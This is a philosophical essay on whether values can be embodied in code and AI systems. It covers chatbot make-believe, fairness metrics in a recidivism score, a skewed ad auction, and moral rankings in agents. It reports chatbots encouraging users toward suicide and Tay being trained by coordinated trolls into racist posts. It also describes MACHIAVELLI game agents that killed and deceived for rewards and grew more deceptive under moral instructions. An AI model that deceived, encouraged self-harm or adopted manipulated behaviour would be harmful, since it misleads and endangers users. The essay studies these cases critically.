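Chatbot characters also report facts. In the University of Exeter summary, Roberts points out that they can follow news, weather forecasts and sports scores and express opinions about them. He warns that a friendly but unreliable character may persuade users to believe things that are false or unethical. Novels also mix fact and invention, and a reader can learn from the Holmes stories that Baker Street is near Regent's Park. It is harder to know which of a chatbot's statements to believe. Suppose one tells a football fan the correct score, adds that it could hardly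 bear to watch the penalties, and promises never to lie to him. He can check the score, and he will probably treat the nerves as make-believe. The promise sounds much like the remark about nerves, but he may rely on it when he next asks about a medicine.

### When the game does harm

Voinea and colleagues accept that users play games of make-believe with chatbots, but they do not think this excuses the companies. They mention a Belgian man who took his own life after a chatbot called Eliza encouraged him to, and Sewell Setzer III, a teenager who died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. People disagree about how far the companies are to blame. Voinea and colleagues compare the companies with Goethe, whose novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) was followed by reports of suicides among young men. Unlike Goethe, who could not watch his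 readers or alter the copies they had bought, a chatbot company can monitor conversations and change the system, so it can foresee some kinds of harm and take steps to prevent them.

Companies may also make it harder for users to keep the game separate from the rest of their lives. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction. A companion chatbot may bring up what a user told it last week and say that it missed him, in an app that looks like the one he uses to message his friends. Character.AI displays a notice that everything its characters say is made up, but a user can know this and still be affected.

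Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, consider chatbots that detect and imitate emotional nuance. Critics worry that users who respond to these chatbots as if they were people will be vulnerable to emotional dependency, exploitation, loss of autonomy and delusion. Friend and Goffin think that the comparison with fiction offers some insight but does not resolve these concerns. At most, the user's pretense rules out delusion. A woman who knows that her chatbot boyfriend is made up may still cancel dinner with her friends to talk to him, and the company may still charge her more for affectionate replies. Roberts's claim that little is at stake morally beneath the surface of these interactions is about the imaginary character, and plenty may still be at stake for the user.

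### From the game to the machine

Someone who literally believes that a chatbot cares about honesty is wrong if it doesn't, and someone who means it as a metaphor is wrong if the likeness is missing. A third person might say it while playing a game in which the chatbot is an honest sea captain. She can be wrong about the game, for instance if the captain has just confessed to fraud, but she has made no claim about the machine that an engineer could refute.

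What is true in her game does not show that the machine has the value. The boys in the wood know their rule, so they can infer from "There's a bear in the thicket" that the thicket contains a stump, but not that it contains anything with teeth. Someone who knows how the captain's game works can infer that the program produced certain sentences, or perhaps only that the player typed a description of an honest man. She could have learned this from the transcript. If the player had asked for a swindler, the same program might have produced sentences that made the character dishonest.

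Pretending that a machine has a value is not evidence for or against its having that value. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky discussed two sisters who decided to play at being sisters. What they pretended was true, but anyone who doubted it would have needed evidence from outside the game, such as their birth certificates.

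## Why one artifact has many true descriptions

Many descriptions of a machine are true at once, so even someone who sets make-believe aside and describes it literally has to choose among them. A program that scores defendants for a court is a long string of digits, a way of ranking people and a source of income for the firm that sells it. Even if the list of true descriptions is endless, it doesn't follow that a critic and a salesman can each choose the one they like as an account of the program's values and both be right. The reasons aren't obvious, and philosophers worked out most of them while writing about human actions.

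### One action under several descriptions

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave several true descriptions of what a man sawing a plank is doing. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life, reproduces her list, in which he is sawing a plank, cutting up oak, cutting up something of Smith's, making the saw squeak and producing a lot of sawdust. The man may know that he is sawing a plank but not that it belongs to Smith. If so, he performs one action that is intentional under the description "sawing a plank" and unintentional under the description "sawing Smith's plank". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with Oedipus, who with a single blow struck a man intentionally and his father unintentionally.

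Anscombe treats an action as intentional only under a description, so the same blow can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another without contradiction. It can't be both hard and not hard, because how hard it was does not depend on how anyone describes it.

Some words for things, like "intentional" for actions, apply only under a description. A cast-iron pump with a cracked valve is broken as a pump but not as a garden ornament, though its weight is the same under both descriptions. Value words often work like "broken". A lending program might be fair as a way of ranking applicants within one district but unfair as a way of dividing the bank's money between districts. Someone who calls the program fair without saying which task they mean has left out part of the claim.

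Anscombe's best-known example is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. Somebody has poisoned the source, and the man knows it. As he works, his arm goes up and down, the pump clicks rhythmically, and his shadow on a rockery looks like a face from one spot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* explains that some of these descriptions form an order. He is moving his arm because he is operating the pump, and he is operating the pump because he is pumping water to the house. On her view, this order exists among the events themselves and doesn't come from the person describing them. The shadow is not part of the order, because he isn't moving his arm to cast it.

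The true descriptions of an artifact have a similar order. The high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, known as the Ordinary, had pedals fixed to its front wheel, so a larger wheel carried the rider farther with each turn. It also put him high up and well forward, where a stone in the road could pitch him over the handlebars. "Fast" and "dangerous" were both true of the machine, but the makers built the wheel high for speed, not to hurt people. Speed therefore explains the wheel's size, while the danger was a side effect, like the shadow on the rockery, though a much more serious one.

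### Physical things with functions

Kroes and Meijers (2002), in *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, trace much of this variety to what they call the dual nature of artifacts. They observe that people think about the world in two ways, as physical objects that interact causally and as agents who represent the world and act in it. Describing a screwdriver requires both. It is a piece of steel with a certain shape and mass, and it is for driving screws. A purely physical description cannot include what the screwdriver is for. Its function is not a sufficient description either, because it can drive screws only if its material is hard enough.

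Computer programs fit this scheme less neatly. Kroes and Meijers think programs share some features with technical artifacts and others with social ones, such as codes of law, which are not physical objects. A bank's lending program may therefore have a physical description, a functional one and also an institutional one. It is a pattern of electrical charges, it ranks applicants, and it is the procedure the bank's managers have to follow.

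In *Technology and Neutrality*, Heyndels (2023) uses the dual nature of artifacts to argue against Pitt, who asked what colour an overpass's values were. Heyndels thinks Pitt assumes that an overpass is only a physical object. If it were, Pitt would be right, since physics has no terms for values. But physics has no terms for functions either, and nobody can describe an overpass as an overpass without mentioning its function. Physical descriptions are necessary but not sufficient for describing an artifact properly.

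His main support is what Kroes calls a logical gap between physical and functional descriptions. A hammer can be good or bad, and a car can malfunction. But a car that won't start follows the same physical laws as one that will, so the physical description alone gives no reason to call either defective. Heyndels adds that engineers, who know most about artifacts, describe them by function all the time.

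A physicalist could answer that physical facts can determine something physics has no word for. Physics has no word for a traffic jam, yet once all the cars are in place, there is a jam. Similarly, a physical account of the hammer and everyone who ever made or used one might settle what hammers are for. Heyndels admits that his argument may not be conclusive and claims only that it shifts the burden of proof. But a weaker conclusion is enough to answer Pitt. Even if the physical facts about the whole world determine what an overpass is for, a list of its height, mass and colour omits its function, so the absence of values from that list proves very little.

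Philosophers also disagree about what gives an artifact its function. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) lists several answers: the designers' intentions, the users' practices and goals, the artifact's role in a larger system (such as a spam filter's role in managing email), and its history of selection and use. Heyndels prefers not to choose among these notions of function, because they explain different things. An aetiological function explains why a thing exists or continues to exist. A system function explains how a thing contributes to what a larger system can do, as a battery contributes to a car's capacity to carry people.

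Either sort can be intended or unintended. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but its users' intention to kill with it helps explain why it continued to exist. A totem pole may strengthen a tribe's sense of identity although no member intends or notices this, and the effect may help explain why the tribe keeps its totem poles. One object can thus have several functions without contradiction. This also lets Heyndels answer Klenk's objection that values fixed by past intentions can never change. Heyndels counts the intentions of later users as well as those of designers, so an old dike that walkers have used as a footpath for a century can come to embody recreation.

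### Other users, other levels of detail

The American philosopher Don Ihde called technologies "multistable", meaning that each has several stable uses. De Boer (2021), in *Explaining multistability*, stresses both parts of the word, "multi" and "stable". People can sleep on a table, eat dinner at it or stage a fencing match on it, but they can't use it to bake a cake. One explanation in the literature is that a technology's material design limits its uses. Ihde's idea therefore allows many descriptions of an artifact to be true, but not every description.

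In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), Pinch and Bijker used the history of the bicycle to illustrate a related sociological idea, which they called interpretative flexibility. Different social groups found different meanings in the same machine. *The Social Construction*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, describes the early riders of high-wheelers as young, well-off men who rode for sport and cared about speed. Women, whom custom had restricted to tricycles, cared about safety and stability. The men admired the high-wheeler, or Ordinary, as a test of nerve, while the women saw what *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* labels the "Unsafe machine".

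That work also draws a stronger conclusion, that different descriptions make different artifacts, so there were many Ordinaries rather than one. Anscombe's treatment of actions is a better model. Just as the man with the saw performs one action under many descriptions, the women and the athletes had one bicycle under many descriptions. They hardly disagreed about the machine. Both groups knew that it threw its riders, which is why it frightened the women and why riding it was a feat for the athletes. If there had been two artifacts, it would also be hard to explain how a single change, such as a smaller wheel, could make the machine safer for one group and duller for the other.

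*The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* finds the relevant groups by looking for people who mention the artifact in the same way. Another weakness of this method is that it could easily miss pedestrians who were knocked down by cyclists but left no record of what they thought of bicycles.

Groups can come to agree on a description. Rosen recounts in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* that the safety bicycle took nineteen years to settle into its familiar form, with low wheels, a chain to the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres. Low wheels and air tyres solved the safety problem that women and elderly men had found in the high-wheeler. The air tyre also reduced the vibration of low-wheeled bicycles. Racing cyclists laughed at it until riders who used it began to win. "A cure for vibration", "a safety device" and "a way to go faster" were all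 true of the tyre, and they remained true when cyclists lost interest in the differences and stopped arguing about it.

Descriptions of an artifact also vary in detail. A bank's software is a computer program, a predictor of credit risk, and a predictor of whether first-time borrowers in one town will miss three payments in a row. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, notes that a broad statement of an artifact's technical function picks out a wide kind of artifact, and a more detailed statement picks out a narrower kind. The most detailed description of the bank's software implies the other two, so all three are true.

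### Why the list never ends

In *Intentions and Consequences*, Arthur Ronald Miller (not the Miller who defends embodied values) starts from the claim that any action has, in principle, infinitely many true descriptions. The same is true of objects. For example, a bridge in New York is less than 10,000 miles from Paris, less than 10,001 miles from Paris, and so on. Each of these statements is true, and no two have the same content.

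True relational descriptions like these are easy to find, because every object stands in some relation to every other, and an object can acquire a new relation without itself changing. The bridge becomes shorter than the tallest tower in Dubai on the day builders finish the tower. Peter Geach called this a mere Cambridge change. True functional descriptions can be nearly as easy to find. Heyndels points out that the water bottle on someone's desk contributes to her capacity to stay hydrated and so, presumably, also to the capacities of her family, her sports club, her company and the global economy.

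We can still state facts about an artifact that has infinitely many true descriptions, because other descriptions of it are false. The statement that the bridge is in Paris is not among the truths about it, just as seven is not among the infinitely many even numbers. Most of the true descriptions are also redundant, since anyone who knows that the bridge is about 3,600 miles from Paris can work out that it is within 10,000 miles, within 10,001 miles, and so on. Pebbles have infinitely many true descriptions too, so having that many can't be what makes claims about an artifact's values doubtful.

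Functions that are easy to attribute cause trouble for theories that move quickly from functions to values. Heyndels argues that an artifact can go against fairness if it contributes to social inequality, even if nobody intended it to. If even the slightest contribution counted, the water bottle would embody prosperity, and Pitt could repeat his complaint that artifacts with so many values might as well have none. Heyndels asks for systematic data, proper statistics and a critical look at alternative explanations before anyone attributes such a function. A camera that fails to track dark-skinned faces would easily pass this test as a contributor to social inequality. The bottle would fail it as a contributor to the world economy, because no economist could detect the difference if it broke.

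### When two descriptions conflict

"The bridge is made of stone" and "The bridge is three metres high" describe different properties, so both can be true. Descriptions of artifacts often differ in this way without conflicting, as the physical and functional descriptions of a screwdriver do.

Other descriptions seem to clash because each leaves out the people it concerns. A woman of the 1870s who called the Ordinary bicycle unsafe and a young athlete who called it safe enough could both be right. The apparent conflict disappears when each speaker adds "for riders like me". The same may be true when one side calls the Iron Dome missile defence a protection and the other calls it a threat. Evidence can still refute a claim limited to one group. If accident records showed that the Ordinary threw athletes as often as anyone else, the young man would be wrong about riders like himself.

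Suppose instead that two surveyors measure the clearance of a bridge at the same point on the same day, and one reports 2.5 metres and the other 3. They are describing one property incompatibly, and at least one of them has made a mistake. The argument about bars on city benches takes this form if the transport authority and its critic each claim to have given the only reason why the bars are there. (Two descriptions of one property need not be rivals, of course. A road that is five miles long is also about eight kilometres long. Whether relabelling the voltages in a circuit yields a rival account of what the circuit computes is a harder question.)

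Ordinary language does not mark these differences, so people can argue for years without noticing what kind of disagreement they are having. The word "equal" is an example.

### A risk score that is both equal and unequal

Imagine a court that uses a program to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend. The program scores two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group 500 people will reoffend, and in the second 200 will. The program flags 375 people in the first group, 300 of them correctly, and 150 in the second group, 120 of them correctly. These totals give the following rates.

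| Measure | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that are right | 300 of 375 (80%) | 120 of 150 (80%) |
| Reoffenders whom the program flags | 300 of 500 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Non-reoffenders whom the program flags | 75 of 500 (15%) | 30 of 800 (3.75%) |
| People whom the program flags | 375 of 1,000 (37.5%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |
| People without a flag who reoffend | 200 of 625 (32%) | 80 of 850 (9.4%) |

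The firm that sells the program claims the program treats the groups equally, because a flag is right 80% of the time in both. A critic disagrees, because people who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group. Although they sound like the two surveyors, both claims are true, because the firm and the critic mean different things by "equally". The firm is referring to the first row of the table and the critic to the third, so each can accept the other's numbers.

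It is natural to ask why the firm doesn't just fix the program so that both rows come out equal. The reason is arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flags that are right, TPR (true positive rate) the share of reoffenders whom the program flags, and FPR (false positive rate) the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. The correct flags make up *p* × TPR of the whole group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which at 80% means one wrong flag for every four right ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrong flags as a share of the whole group, and dividing by the share who do not reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives the rate among them:

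FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

This is 1 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 15%, for the first group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 3.75%, for the second. The results differ only because of *p*, since the last two factors are the same for both groups.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed the general result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If two groups reoffend at different rates and a program's flags are equally reliable for both, then the groups must differ in the share of non-reoffenders it flags, the share of reoffenders it misses, or both. The only exceptions are programs whose flags are always right or always wrong.

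The firm could try to repair the imaginary program by equalizing the two groups' false positive rates. It could raise the second group's rate to 15% by flagging another 90 people who will not reoffend, but then only 120 of the 240 flags in that group would be right, and a flag would be much less reliable there than in the first group. Or it could cut the first group's rate to 3.75%, but if the flags in that group stayed 80% reliable, the program would catch only 75 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 300.

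A real dispute took this form in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a higher-risk label. Northpointe, which sold the score, replied that its predictions were about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova's result explains how both companies' claims could have been largely right.

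They could all accept the table and still argue about which row a court should care about most, and more arithmetic won't settle that. A judge who reads a flag wants to know how often flags are right. A defendant who is not going to reoffend has more reason to care how often people like him are flagged. Both may also want to know whether "reoffend" means committing another crime or, as it usually does in the data, being arrested for one. If the police watch one group more closely than the other, differences in arrests won't match differences in crime, which affects how to read every row of the table.

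### Choosing among the true descriptions

Some descriptions of the program are still better than others, and many are false. A salesman who claims that the program flags the same share of each group is wrong under every definition in the table, because it flags 37.5% of one group and 15% of another. When a word has several reasonable definitions, a speaker can choose one, but he then has to accept the result it gives.

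True descriptions also differ in how useful they are for predicting what would happen if conditions changed. Suppose 500 people in the second group reoffend next year, up from 200 this year. If the program still flags 60% of reoffenders and 3.75% of everyone else, it will make 300 correct flags and about 19 wrong ones, so 94% of its flags will be right. If instead 80% of its flags are still right and it still catches 60% of reoffenders, it will wrongly flag 15% of those who don't reoffend. This year's totals are compatible with both forecasts. Finding out which rates would hold steady requires studying how the program works or trying it on new people. A description based on such a study is more useful than an equally true one that only summarizes the 2,000 people already in the table.

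Some descriptions also explain better than others, and more detail does not always make a description explain better. The philosopher Hilary Putnam asked why a square peg slightly less than an inch across won't go through a round hole an inch wide. A physicist could in principle track every atom in the peg and the board. But a better explanation is that both are rigid and the peg is too wide at the corners, because this applies to every rigid peg of that size, whatever it is made of. Which description explains best also depends on the question. Saying that the Ordinary was built for speed explains its tall wheel. To explain why its rider broke his collarbone, we would say instead that the bicycle puts the rider's weight almost over the front axle.

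The purpose of the enquiry narrows the choice further. Ferrario describes officials buying two face-recognition systems for border control at two airports. Both use the same underlying models and are equally accurate, but one is faster, and the vendor charges far more for it. The officials know about the difference in speed but count them as the same system, because passengers are queuing anyway and a slightly quicker result doesn't help them. The vendor counts them as different products. On Ferrario's test, two AI systems are the same if they have the same technical function, have to meet the same requirements and meet them to the same degree, so the answer depends on whether speed is one of the requirements.

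Purposes can be self-serving, so this standard is the easiest to abuse. Bernard Williams and Michael Tanner accused Anscombe herself of picking descriptions to get the result she wanted. She had argued that a couple who use contraception and a couple who confine sex to infertile days perform different kinds of act, even if both want to avoid a pregnancy. Williams and Tanner replied that the second couple also take steps to make sex infertile, and that these steps are central to what they are doing. They objected that Anscombe had left out a relevant description, and they supported this by pointing to what the couples do. They did not argue that every description is as good as any other.

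The usual way to answer a convenient description is to add an inconvenient one that is also true. Some people defended President Truman's decision to drop the atomic bomb by arguing that he had merely signed a piece of paper. Anscombe replied that by signing it he had also ordered the killing of innocent people. Similarly, the firm can truthfully call its risk score "decision support", but the score also wrongly flagged 75 people in the first group.

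## The argument that code cannot contain values

People accept some descriptions of an artifact and ignore countless others that are equally true. Johnson and Verdicchio infer from this that the values people find in an AI system remain in the people. They object to talk of "embedding" values in AI, which suggests that an engineer can put fairness into a program as a cook puts salt into soup. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

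1. Values are things that people regard as important. They are abstract and social, and people keep reinterpreting them.
2. A computational artifact is a concrete thing, a series of 0s and 1s in a machine.
3. Something abstract and social cannot be in something concrete and computational.
4. So values are not in computational artifacts.
5. When people attribute a value to an AI system, they respond to effects that the code produces together with human behaviour, and to the meaning those effects have for them. Their attributions therefore make sense only for the sociotechnical system.

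Johnson and Verdicchio reject the word "embedding" even for sociotechnical systems. Such a system includes people, so it isn't the wrong kind of thing to contain values. They object because "embedding" suggests inserting something already fixed, whereas they think technology and values continually reshape each other.

### Changing values and concrete things

People do reinterpret values. In one of Johnson and Verdicchio's examples, respect for persons was not connected with medicine until the 1970s, when people took it to require doctors to get patients' informed consent before experimenting on them. People still disagree about what privacy requires. Some companies think they respect it if customers accept a long policy by default, without reading it, but activists call this a sham.

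But a speaker can still state a fact with a value word whose meaning shifts if she says which meaning she intends, as with "equally" in the dispute over the risk score. A 1955 car without seat belts may have been safe by its first owner's standards and is unsafe by ours, although the car is the same.

The premise that something abstract cannot be in something concrete is harder to defend. A play is abstract and social, and people reinterpret it: directors have presented Shylock as a clown, a villain and a victim. Ink is concrete. Yet one book on a shelf contains *The Merchant of Venice* and the book next to it contains *Macbeth*. Johnson and Verdicchio could reply that ink carries a play only for people who can read. That is true, but the same people can read both books, so the difference between the plays must come from the ink. (This removes one obstacle and does no more than that. Carrying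 a story is different from favouring an outcome, and code might be unable to carry values for some other reason.)

The premise that nothing abstract and social can be in a concrete thing would also keep values out of people. A brain is a concrete thing, so fairness would be no more in a judge's head than in a bank's computer. Johnson and Verdicchio would presumably answer that people entertain notions of value, so the judge can think about fairness and care about it. But that answer relies on what people can do. The difference between abstract and concrete things doesn't show that a program can't represent fairness, favour it or care about it, and each of those claims needs a separate argument.

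Programs may not even be concrete. Two laptops can run the same program, just as two books can contain the same play. Johnson and Verdicchio acknowledge in a note that algorithms may lack the concreteness of ordinary artifacts.

### A job advertisement that fewer women saw

Johnson and Verdicchio's examples are more persuasive than their premise about categories. The best documented is an advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019) describes how a small careers website ran it on Facebook in 191 countries, asking Facebook to show it to both men and women over 18. Facebook chooses which advertisement a user sees through an auction, whose result depends on how much each advertiser will pay for a click and how likely the user is to click. The website started by offering up to 20 cents a click. In 29 countries,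 mostly wealthy ones, it had to raise this limit to get enough viewers, but never above 60 cents.

The algorithm showed the advertisement to over 20% more men than women, and the gap was especially large among people in their prime career years. Lambrecht and Tucker ruled out a lack of interest among women, because women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click on it. They also ruled out a shortage of women on the site. If the algorithm had learned local prejudices, the gap should have been larger in countries where women have less education or fewer jobs, but it showed no relation to World Bank figures on either.

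Price did fit the pattern. Advertisers pay more to reach women, especially in the age group where the gap was largest. Women control much household spending, and data from an online retailer showed that women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men to buy something. Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* reports that a click cost about 12 cents for either sex and only a small fraction of a cent more for women, but Tucker says such differences can add up.

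An auction can show an advertisement to more men than women even when it applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose the website bids 20 cents for each of 100 men and 100 women, all equally likely to click, and the best rival bid is below 20 cents for 60 of the men but only 50 of the women. The advertisement then reaches 60 men and 50 women, or 20% more men. Lambrecht and Tucker did not run a randomised experiment, but similar campaigns on three other platforms also reached more men than women.

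Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the bias was not in the code, because it came from the code working together with advertisers' preferences and people's ideas about gender. Lambrecht and Tucker give this conclusion some support, since they think a regulator who read the code would probably have found a rule for keeping advertisers' costs down, and could not have foreseen the gap without knowing the market.

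But a cruder program could have a line that withholds the advertisement from every user whose record has a 1 in a certain place, where 1 stands for "female". Johnson and Verdicchio would say that gender isn't in this code either, because the 1 stands for "female" only by agreement. Even so, a regulator who knew of the agreement could tell from that line that women would not see the advertisement, whatever other advertisers were paying. The real program was more innocent in this important respect, but it took evidence about clicks and prices to show that. If the premise about categories were true, neither program would contain bias, and no evidence would be needed to show it.

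This difference is close to what people who think code can contain values mean by "in". For Swoboda and Lauwaert, who treat "in" as figurative, saying that a technology is laden with a value means that its design alone gives good reason to expect results in line with that value. By this test, the crude program is laden with discrimination and the cost-cutting program isn't. So someone can agree with Johnson and Verdicchio about the advertisement and still think that other programs embody values.

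Changing code can help fix a problem even when reading the code would not reveal it. Lambrecht and Tucker tried running separate campaigns for men and women, but the platform automatically rejected them because American federal law prohibits aiming a job advertisement at only one sex. They suggest that platforms could let advertisers choose to reach different groups equally. That option would require new code, and it would change who saw the advertisement even if rival advertisers kept bidding as before. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that redesign can help but insist that it has to involve much more than recoding. In this case, somebody would have to decide that reaching women equally was worth the extra money.

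### Tay and its users

Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot, in March 2016. Tay learned habits of speech from the people who wrote to it on Twitter. A group of trolls coordinated their messages to exploit this, and Tay soon posted racist, sexist and antisemitic remarks. Microsoft shut it down in less than a day. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reports that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised within two days of the launch for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets".

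Johnson and Verdicchio accept that Tay was a racist AI, provided that "Tay" means the sociotechnical system, including the users from whom the program learned. They deny that the racism was in the lines of code, and point out that Microsoft's programmers could not have prevented every unacceptable remark just by rewriting those lines. The programmers would also have needed up-to-date knowledge of a society's attitudes and some control over who talked to Tay.

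Whether users belong in the explanation depends on what Tay had learned. Suppose Microsoft had copied the program, with everything it had stored, onto a computer that no troll could reach, and a polite stranger had talked to it. If Tay had only been repeating what trolls typed, the copy would not have insulted her, and Johnson and Verdicchio's description would be a good one. But if Tay had learned to compose insults, the copy would have composed some for her too. The trolls would be the source of that ability, as parents are the source of a child's accent, but they would have no part in the conversation. Johnson and Verdicchio describe learning programs as altering their own code through contact with people, so they have some reason to expect that the effects could last after the contact ends.

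On Kroes and van de Poel's account, the copy would embody racism only if somebody had designed it for that purpose. Microsoft had not, but the trolls arguably had, if deliberately training a program counts as designing it.

### When the enemy changes tactics

Johnson and Verdicchio's third case is Iron Dome, a system that detects incoming missiles, calculates whether they are heading for a valuable target, and tries to intercept them. Johnson and Verdicchio imagine a period in which it stops every missile that Hamas fires. On van de Poel's account, the designers would have intended the value of defending Israeli lives, and the system would have both embodied and realised it. Later in the scenario, Hamas finds a tactic that works, perhaps launching too many missiles at once or firing from too close for them to be intercepted in time, and Israelis die even though the code has not changed.

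Johnson and Verdicchio ask whether the value has left the code, whether the opposite value, harming Israeli lives, has entered it, and whether Hamas put it there. They expect readers to find these questions absurd, and they take this to show that people had attributed the value to the system because of its effects.

The distinction between embodied and realised values answers much of this. If missiles get through Iron Dome one night, it has failed to realise the value of protecting people, but it may still be suited to protecting them. The failure also does not give it the value of harming them, because the missiles did the harm and might have done more without Iron Dome.

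But if every attacker adopted the new tactic and Iron Dome never stopped another missile, it would no longer be apt to protect anyone in ordinary conditions. On van de Poel's account, it would then no longer embody protection, even though nobody had touched the code. Johnson and Verdicchio are therefore right that code alone does not determine whether a system embodies this value. But people's attributions do not determine it either. If Hamas kept its new tactic secret for a week, a general who called Iron Dome a shield that week would be wrong. Similarly, a vaccine can stop protecting people when a virus mutates, even if doctors continue to recommend it.

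### Possible attributions and true ones

Johnson and Verdicchio argue that values are not in code. They add that people may still be able to attribute values to pure computation, but they think that doing so in public debate misleads listeners.

The caveat that people attribute values to code does not weaken the claim that code cannot contain them. Someone can admit that people have attributed anger to volcanoes without believing that volcanoes get angry. But the dispute is about whether such attributions are ever correct, and the caveat concedes only that people make them. Nobody had denied that, and even Pitt knows that people call bridges racist.

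The caveat leaves Johnson and Verdicchio's answer to that question unclear. Their list of the ways people attribute values begins with "descriptively." If a descriptive attribution of a value to code can be true, then code can carry values in the sense that most of their opponents defend. If every such attribution is false, the speakers are wrong, and calling them misleading is too mild. Johnson and Verdicchio's statement that strings of code do not contain values suggests that the speakers are wrong, but their general reason for it is the weak premise about categories. In practice, the caveat reduces their claim that values cannot be in code to advice about how to talk.

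The advice has some merit. A minister who hears that sexism is in an advertising program's code may order the company to publish the code, and the case of the careers advertisement suggests that she might learn very little from it. But hearing that code never contains values could also mislead her. If a company really had written the line that excluded women, its lawyers could tell her that the sexism was in society. Researchers could test which wording misleads people more often, but Johnson and Verdicchio offer no such evidence.

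### Agents that rank their options

Some philosophers think AI is a better candidate for carrying values than a bridge. Iason Gabriel and Vafa Ghazavi write in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) that people can encode a richer set of values in AI systems than in simpler artefacts. Swoboda and Lauwaert agree and try to show how. Pitt's point that artifacts endorse nothing seems right about a bridge, but an artificial agent (a program that pursues goals by selecting actions) does make choices.

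Swoboda and Lauwaert identify a value by the ranking of choices it produces. In their example, a customer in a bookshop could slip an expensive book into her bag without anyone noticing. Because she is honest, she ranks this below putting the book back on the shelf. They conclude that a program embodies honesty if it contains a model of honesty that produces the same ranking and the program reliably acts on that ranking.

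Swoboda and Lauwaert take their evidence from MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text-based games that Pan and colleagues used in 2023 to test artificial agents. The player reads a scene and picks one of several actions. In one scene, a masked hunter is holding the player at gunpoint when an ally distracts him, and the player can shoot the hunter, grab his rifle or kick his legs from under him. Killing him counts as an achievement. Swoboda and Lauwaert say that an agent with no moral values, trained only to collect achievements, will choose to shoot.

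Pan and colleagues gave one agent of this kind an "artificial conscience", a language model they had trained on people's moral judgments about ordinary situations. It scored each available action for immorality, and a higher score lowered the reward the agent expected from that action. They also used the language model GPT-4 as a player and instructed it to be kind and humble and not to lie, steal or harm others. They recorded 13 kinds of misconduct, including killing, stealing and deception, so Swoboda and Lauwaert could compare each agent with a version that lacked the artificial conscience or the moral instructions.

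The agent with the artificial conscience behaved better in ten categories and worse in three: deception, betrayal and trespassing. GPT-4 with the moral instructions did marginally worse on deception and better on everything else. It did best overall when the researchers also told it not to care about achievements, some of which require bad behaviour, including one that requires the player to be very mean to a child.

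The agents are old, so their scores don't show how current systems behave. But the comparison still shows that changing an agent can change how it ranks options while the games and the surrounding society stay the same. Swoboda and Lauwaert list honesty among the values that agents can embody, but both moral additions made deception slightly or clearly worse. They suggest that the judgments used to train the artificial conscience may not have clearly marked white lies as immoral, but they could not check this because they had no access to the data. By their own test of reliable choice, the experiment is stronger evidence that the agents embodied a concern for avoiding harm than that they embodied honesty.

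The version of GPT-4 with moral instructions also makes it harder to say where the value is. The instructions were a paragraph of text, and without it the same model would go back to behaving worse. Johnson and Verdicchio could say, largely correctly, that the value came from whoever wrote the paragraph. But pasting the same paragraph into a spreadsheet would do nothing, so GPT-4 must have contributed the ability to turn "do not steal" into choices about particular scenes.

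They could also reply more generally that the agents only ranked actions by numbers, and that people supplied the moral meaning. People made the judgments in the training data, labelled the actions in the games and called the numbers immorality scores. An observer with no idea of morality would see a program that picked some strings of text more often than others. This seems right about the meaning of the scores, but people did not supply the results. They decide what counts as stealing, much as they decide how long a metre is, and they still have to run the agents to find out how often each one steals. If people's interpretations had settled the matter, Swoboda and Lauwaert would not have had to explain away the figures for deception. (Whether a machine computes any particular ranking independently of an observer is a separate question.)

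A stronger objection is that Pitt spoke of endorsing a state of affairs, and ranking something first is not obviously the same as endorsing it. A clerk may rank job applicants by criteria he thinks are stupid. Swoboda and Lauwaert do not claim that their agents are conscious or have beliefs and desires as people do. They have good evidence that a moral ranking can guide a program, unlike a dike, but they have not shown that the program cares whether the ranking is good.

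### Preferences without a life to maintain

A machine might also lack values of its own because it has nothing at stake. Heylighen (2026) develops this argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, starting from how organisms survive. An organism constantly rebuilds its parts, and it dies if it goes too long without food or energy. Some things therefore help it to continue and others threaten it, and Heylighen thinks this difference is the origin of good and bad. Natural selection has equipped organisms to respond to the difference before it is too late, as when an animal spits out a bitter berry and avoids being poisoned. On his view, human values grew out of many layers of such mechanisms.

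AI systems have no such process to protect, because they produce answers for people rather than their own parts. Heylighen says that if a data centre loses power, the AI just stops and the staff have to restart it. He concludes that current AI systems have "acquired preferences" and not "inherent values".

Heylighen disagrees with Johnson and Verdicchio's view that machines do not contain values. He thinks that a language model can have values, but that it absorbs them from the human writing it learns from. If a model completes the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it will very probably continue with a condemnation, because that is how people usually write about killing.

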